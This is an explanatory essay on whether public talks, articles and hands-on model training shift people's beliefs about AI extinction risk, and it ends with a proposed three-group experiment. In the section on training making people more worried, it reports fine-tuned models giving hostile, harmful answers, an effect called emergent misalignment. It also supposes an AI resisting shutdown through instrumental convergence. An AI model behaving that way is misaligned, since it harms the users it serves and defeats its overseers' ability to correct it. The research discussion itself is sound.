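On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

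Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on an event that about 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in an anonymous survey beforehand, 113 filled it in afterwards, and 89 did both. Half of the 89 worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose by a single range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, while the average rose by less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

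The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 per cent. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93 per cent and rose to 96 per cent. Strong agreement rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent.

People who had heard less about the subject before the event changed their estimates more:

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
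|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. If two people change their minds and either direction is equally likely, both will go down one time in four. The overall pattern is much less likely to be chance (p < .001), and it makes sense that an argument has most effect on people who haven't heard it before. However, the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they had known little, which would produce part of this pattern.

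The two surveys were little more than an hour apart, so outside events can't explain the change. Some people may have changed their answers to please the researchers, since they had just heard the speaker argue for a high number, although the anonymous polling should have made this less likely. Kestin and Soares suggest that people really updated their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker could have that effect even if his arguments were weak.

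The audience was also unusual. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5 per cent. People who spend an evening on a book with this title are probably more willing than most to believe its argument. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so the change may have faded.

### Articles and headlines

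Reading about AI's dangers can change some views in one session. In the 815-person experiment by Hou and colleagues, 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about severe risks, including a warning that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. On loss of human control, the topic closest to catastrophic risk, the data were too weak to show whether views had changed.

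The shift in beliefs about society is also the more reliable of the two, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading, while the questions about safety testing changed. If the later questions described things that are harder to test for, confidence would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing these readers with people who had read something else would have addressed this, but Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the group.

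They did make such a comparison for human-like wording. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control. The evidence was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers.

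Describing AI in human terms did not by itself make these readers more afraid of losing control of it. But Hou and colleagues did not change the wording of the danger articles, so the experiment didn't test whether human-like wording makes an explicit warning more frightening. Freire and colleagues think such language may make speculative AI agents more vivid, but say its role in people's fears still needs testing.

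*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest randomised test of risk messages. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either no headlines or five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

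Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign that it does, and people in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. People can also believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting it to. Someone might rate the possibility higher after reading that scientists are worried, and still think that engineers will solve the problem.

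The tone of a message matters too. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a master's project at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of both, or nothing. Of those who read nothing, 2 per cent rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the frightening article. All three articles increased support for regulating AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, perhaps because its readers thought regulation would work, but it was not significantly higher than after the others. Johanna warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

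A message can also change beliefs without moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least.

These experiments show that explicit arguments about catastrophe can raise concern modestly and at least briefly. Experts seem harder to persuade, since short readings made little difference to the AI researchers in Field's survey. Neither the experiments nor the survey shows whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Researchers can compare trust in a chatbot with how often it answers correctly, but they have no such record for human extinction, so a rise or fall in concern is not in itself an improvement.

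### Courses in which adults train models

The easiest people to study would be those already taking courses. ARENA, a programme in London that prepares people for technical work on AI safety, ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026 with 29 participants. They built neural networks, fine-tuned language models and examined how models work internally. This work is far closer to professional model training than anything in a school workshop.

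All 29 participants answered surveys at the start and end. Their average confidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, rose from 4.0 to 7.0 out of 10. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7. The second question is the closest published measure of a belief about risk, but it is a weak one, because people can become surer of a career because they enjoy the work or like their colleagues, without thinking catastrophe any more likely.

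Even answers to a direct question about risk would have been hard to interpret. ARENA selected participants from about 370 applicants, partly by how likely they were to work on AI safety, so most probably took the risk seriously from the beginning. They also spent five weeks in an office full of safety researchers, so if they had become more worried, conversations with those researchers could have been the reason.

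Other programmes also combine building with persuasion. At bootcamps run by ML4Good, participants build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch and attend sessions on how AI might cause harm. An organiser told Gergő in an interview that participants agree in advance to complete surveys afterwards. Adding a question about catastrophic risk would take little effort, but any change in beliefs could be due to the programming, the talks or both.

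*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) evaluated a seven-week university course in Japan that taught AI safety without programming. Nineteen of the 35 students answered a questionnaire at the end, and 84 per cent of those respondents felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of learning to reason about ethics and safety. The questionnaire covered learning and satisfaction, and none was given before the course for comparison. Some reading courses ask participants at the end whether they have become more or less worried about AI, but this relies on their memory of what they used to think. Participants in these courses also read about risk rather than train a model.

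### Why training might make people less worried

One argument is that training a model will reassure people. A child who fools a classifier with a picture of a puppy in sunglasses sees how easily it fails. The classifier has no plan and doesn't try to avoid being fooled. It looks like a tool that doesn't work very well, so the child may conclude that stories about AI taking over the world are silly.

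The observation is correct, but it supports the conclusion only if other AI systems resemble the classifier in the ways that matter. A classifier only picks a label, whereas an AI agent of late 2026 can take a goal, break it into steps, write and run programs, check the results and try something else when a step fails. The worry about losing control is about systems that do this better than people. A classifier doesn't act at all, so its failures provide almost no evidence of what a capable agent would do.

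Probability makes this clearer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable. They expect a classroom classifier to fail on a dog in sunglasses 95 per cent of the time, whether advanced AI proves controllable or not. After seeing the failure, their estimate should be

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10

The estimate hasn't changed, because the failure was just as likely either way. An observation should change the estimate only if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

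Failing at one task doesn't make a system harmless. A program that misreads pictures could cause an accident if someone let it steer a car, and a system that is poor at recognising dogs might be excellent at finding security flaws in software. But people may not reason this carefully, and a child who fixes every failure by adding a few pictures could conclude that people can always correct AI. It is an open question whether children do draw this conclusion, and whether it lasts once they use a capable agent.

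### Why training might make people more worried

The opposite argument is that trainers can also see a model behave in ways they didn't expect, because its behaviour comes from the examples they chose instead of written rules. Someone who has seen this may find it easier to believe that a company could build a powerful system without knowing what it will do.

Research on fine-tuning gives this argument some support. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This did not happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security lesson. Later researchers produced similar effects by training on other narrow material, including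 bad medical advice. This spread from narrow training to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others because it uses the same weights for everything it writes. Training on flawed code could teach it a narrow rule about code or make it more inclined to harm users in general, and either change would help it reproduce the examples. The trainer can't tell from the falling error which change has happened, and has to ask the model about something other than code to find out.

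A beginner is unlikely to see emergent misalignment. A unicorn classifier can only answer "unicorn" or "narwhal", so it has no broader behavior to change, and a tiny language model that writes "radioise" can't give coherent harmful advice. People would have to fine-tune a fluent model and then question it on subjects unrelated to the training data. Some students now learn about such experiments in courses. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* mentions one in the first lecture of a university course, and ARENA has added exercises on emergent misalignment for its next group.

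For emergent misalignment to cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to be capable enough to do enormous damage, and its developers would have to miss the problem or fail to correct it. Researchers have found that a little further training on good examples can largely reverse the effect in some models, which is somewhat reassuring. Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable at 10 per cent. If they think emergent misalignment is twice as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, their estimate should rise to about 18 per cent (odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9). If they think it is equally likely in both, their estimate shouldn't change. People who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about this ratio as well.

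People can learn the result of a published experiment by reading about it. Repeating the experiment makes the result more vivid but adds little evidence about the world. If training a model makes people more worried than a good explanation would, this may be because they remember the lesson better or find it easier to believe.

### Fearing AI without thinking it feels

Either change in worry could happen without people changing how much of a mind they see in AI. Instrumental convergence, for example, could lead a system to resist being switched off even if it felt nothing.

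*Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how Geoff Anders spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes trying to convince them that AI will kill everyone. He asked students to plan on behalf of an AI whose only goal was to become the best possible chess player. They began with plans for studying chess. Anders pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power, so the students gave the AI a backup generator. He then asked what would happen if people refused to install one. The students' planning had led to a conflict between the AI and people, although the AI's goal didn't concern people or require emotions.

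Surveys before and after showed that the students came to expect AI to have a larger and worse impact. There was no comparison group, and Anders had also shown them clips from *Terminator 2* and chosen material that he thought they would find "freaky". He was testing a method of persuasion, so the result doesn't show what students would conclude from a balanced lesson. But the chess exercise does separate danger from malice, which the films combine, because the danger in the exercise comes from planning.

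Some routes to catastrophe don't require an AI with goals. The articles in Johanna's experiment also described misuse, such as people using AI to create a new pandemic. A person could think AI is only a tool and still fear what someone might do with it. But teaching children that a robot has no feelings might still make them less afraid if their fear came from imagining an angry robot, so researchers need to measure both whether people think AI has feelings and whether they think it is dangerous.

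### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the effect of training a model by randomly assigning adults who have never done it to one of three two-hour sessions. The first group would fine-tune a fluent language model on text they had chosen, look for failures, change the text and train again. Each person in the second group would get the same explanations but watch a recording of someone from the first group, seeing the same failures without causing or fixing them. The third group would spend the time on something unrelated, such as learning to edit a film.

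Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of doing the training oneself, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of learning how training works. Instructors would follow a script and not say whether AI has feelings, deserves trust or poses a danger. Otherwise, the experiment might only measure whether people remembered what the instructor told them.

Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions about an ordinary commercial chatbot and about AI in general:

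| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in AI | Separate ratings for planning and deciding, and for feeling |
| Trust and reliance | A trust rating, plus a quiz with advice that is sometimes wrong, recording which answers people accept |
| Catastrophic risk | The chance of a clearly described catastrophe by a given year, plus agreement that people will be able to turn advanced AI off |

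The researchers would repeat these measurements three months later, because beliefs may revert once people go back to using AI in daily life. They could also ask people for the best argument for and against worrying about AI, to see whether they understood the dispute better, whichever side they took.

The experiment would have to be large. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

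n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a small difference of 0.2, this gives

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

So each group needs about 390 people, or nearly 1,200 across all three. Druga and Ko studied 52 children in total. If a fifth of the participants didn't return after three months, the study would have to start with 490 in each group. Applying the Bonferroni correction to three main outcomes would raise the number needed at follow-up to about 520 per group, and the starting number to 650.

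A difference of 0.2 standard deviations may be optimistic for catastrophic risk. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, it amounts to 6 points, about as much as the Harvard audience's average changed after an hour on the subject. A training session that never mentions catastrophe would probably change estimates by less. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require four times as many people, almost 1,600 in each group.

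Asking the same questions beforehand would let researchers adjust for how much people differed to begin with. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of .7, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2. But the first questionnaire would reveal what the study was about, unless researchers asked the questions several weeks earlier as part of a longer survey on other subjects.

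Training might also affect how people respond to arguments about risk, even if it doesn't change their beliefs by itself. A study could test this by having half of each group read an article about AI's dangers after the session. People who had just watched a model fail might dismiss the article, while those surprised by their own model might find it more convincing. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in the article's effect between the training and explanation groups would take about 3,100 people, four times as many as simply comparing the two groups.
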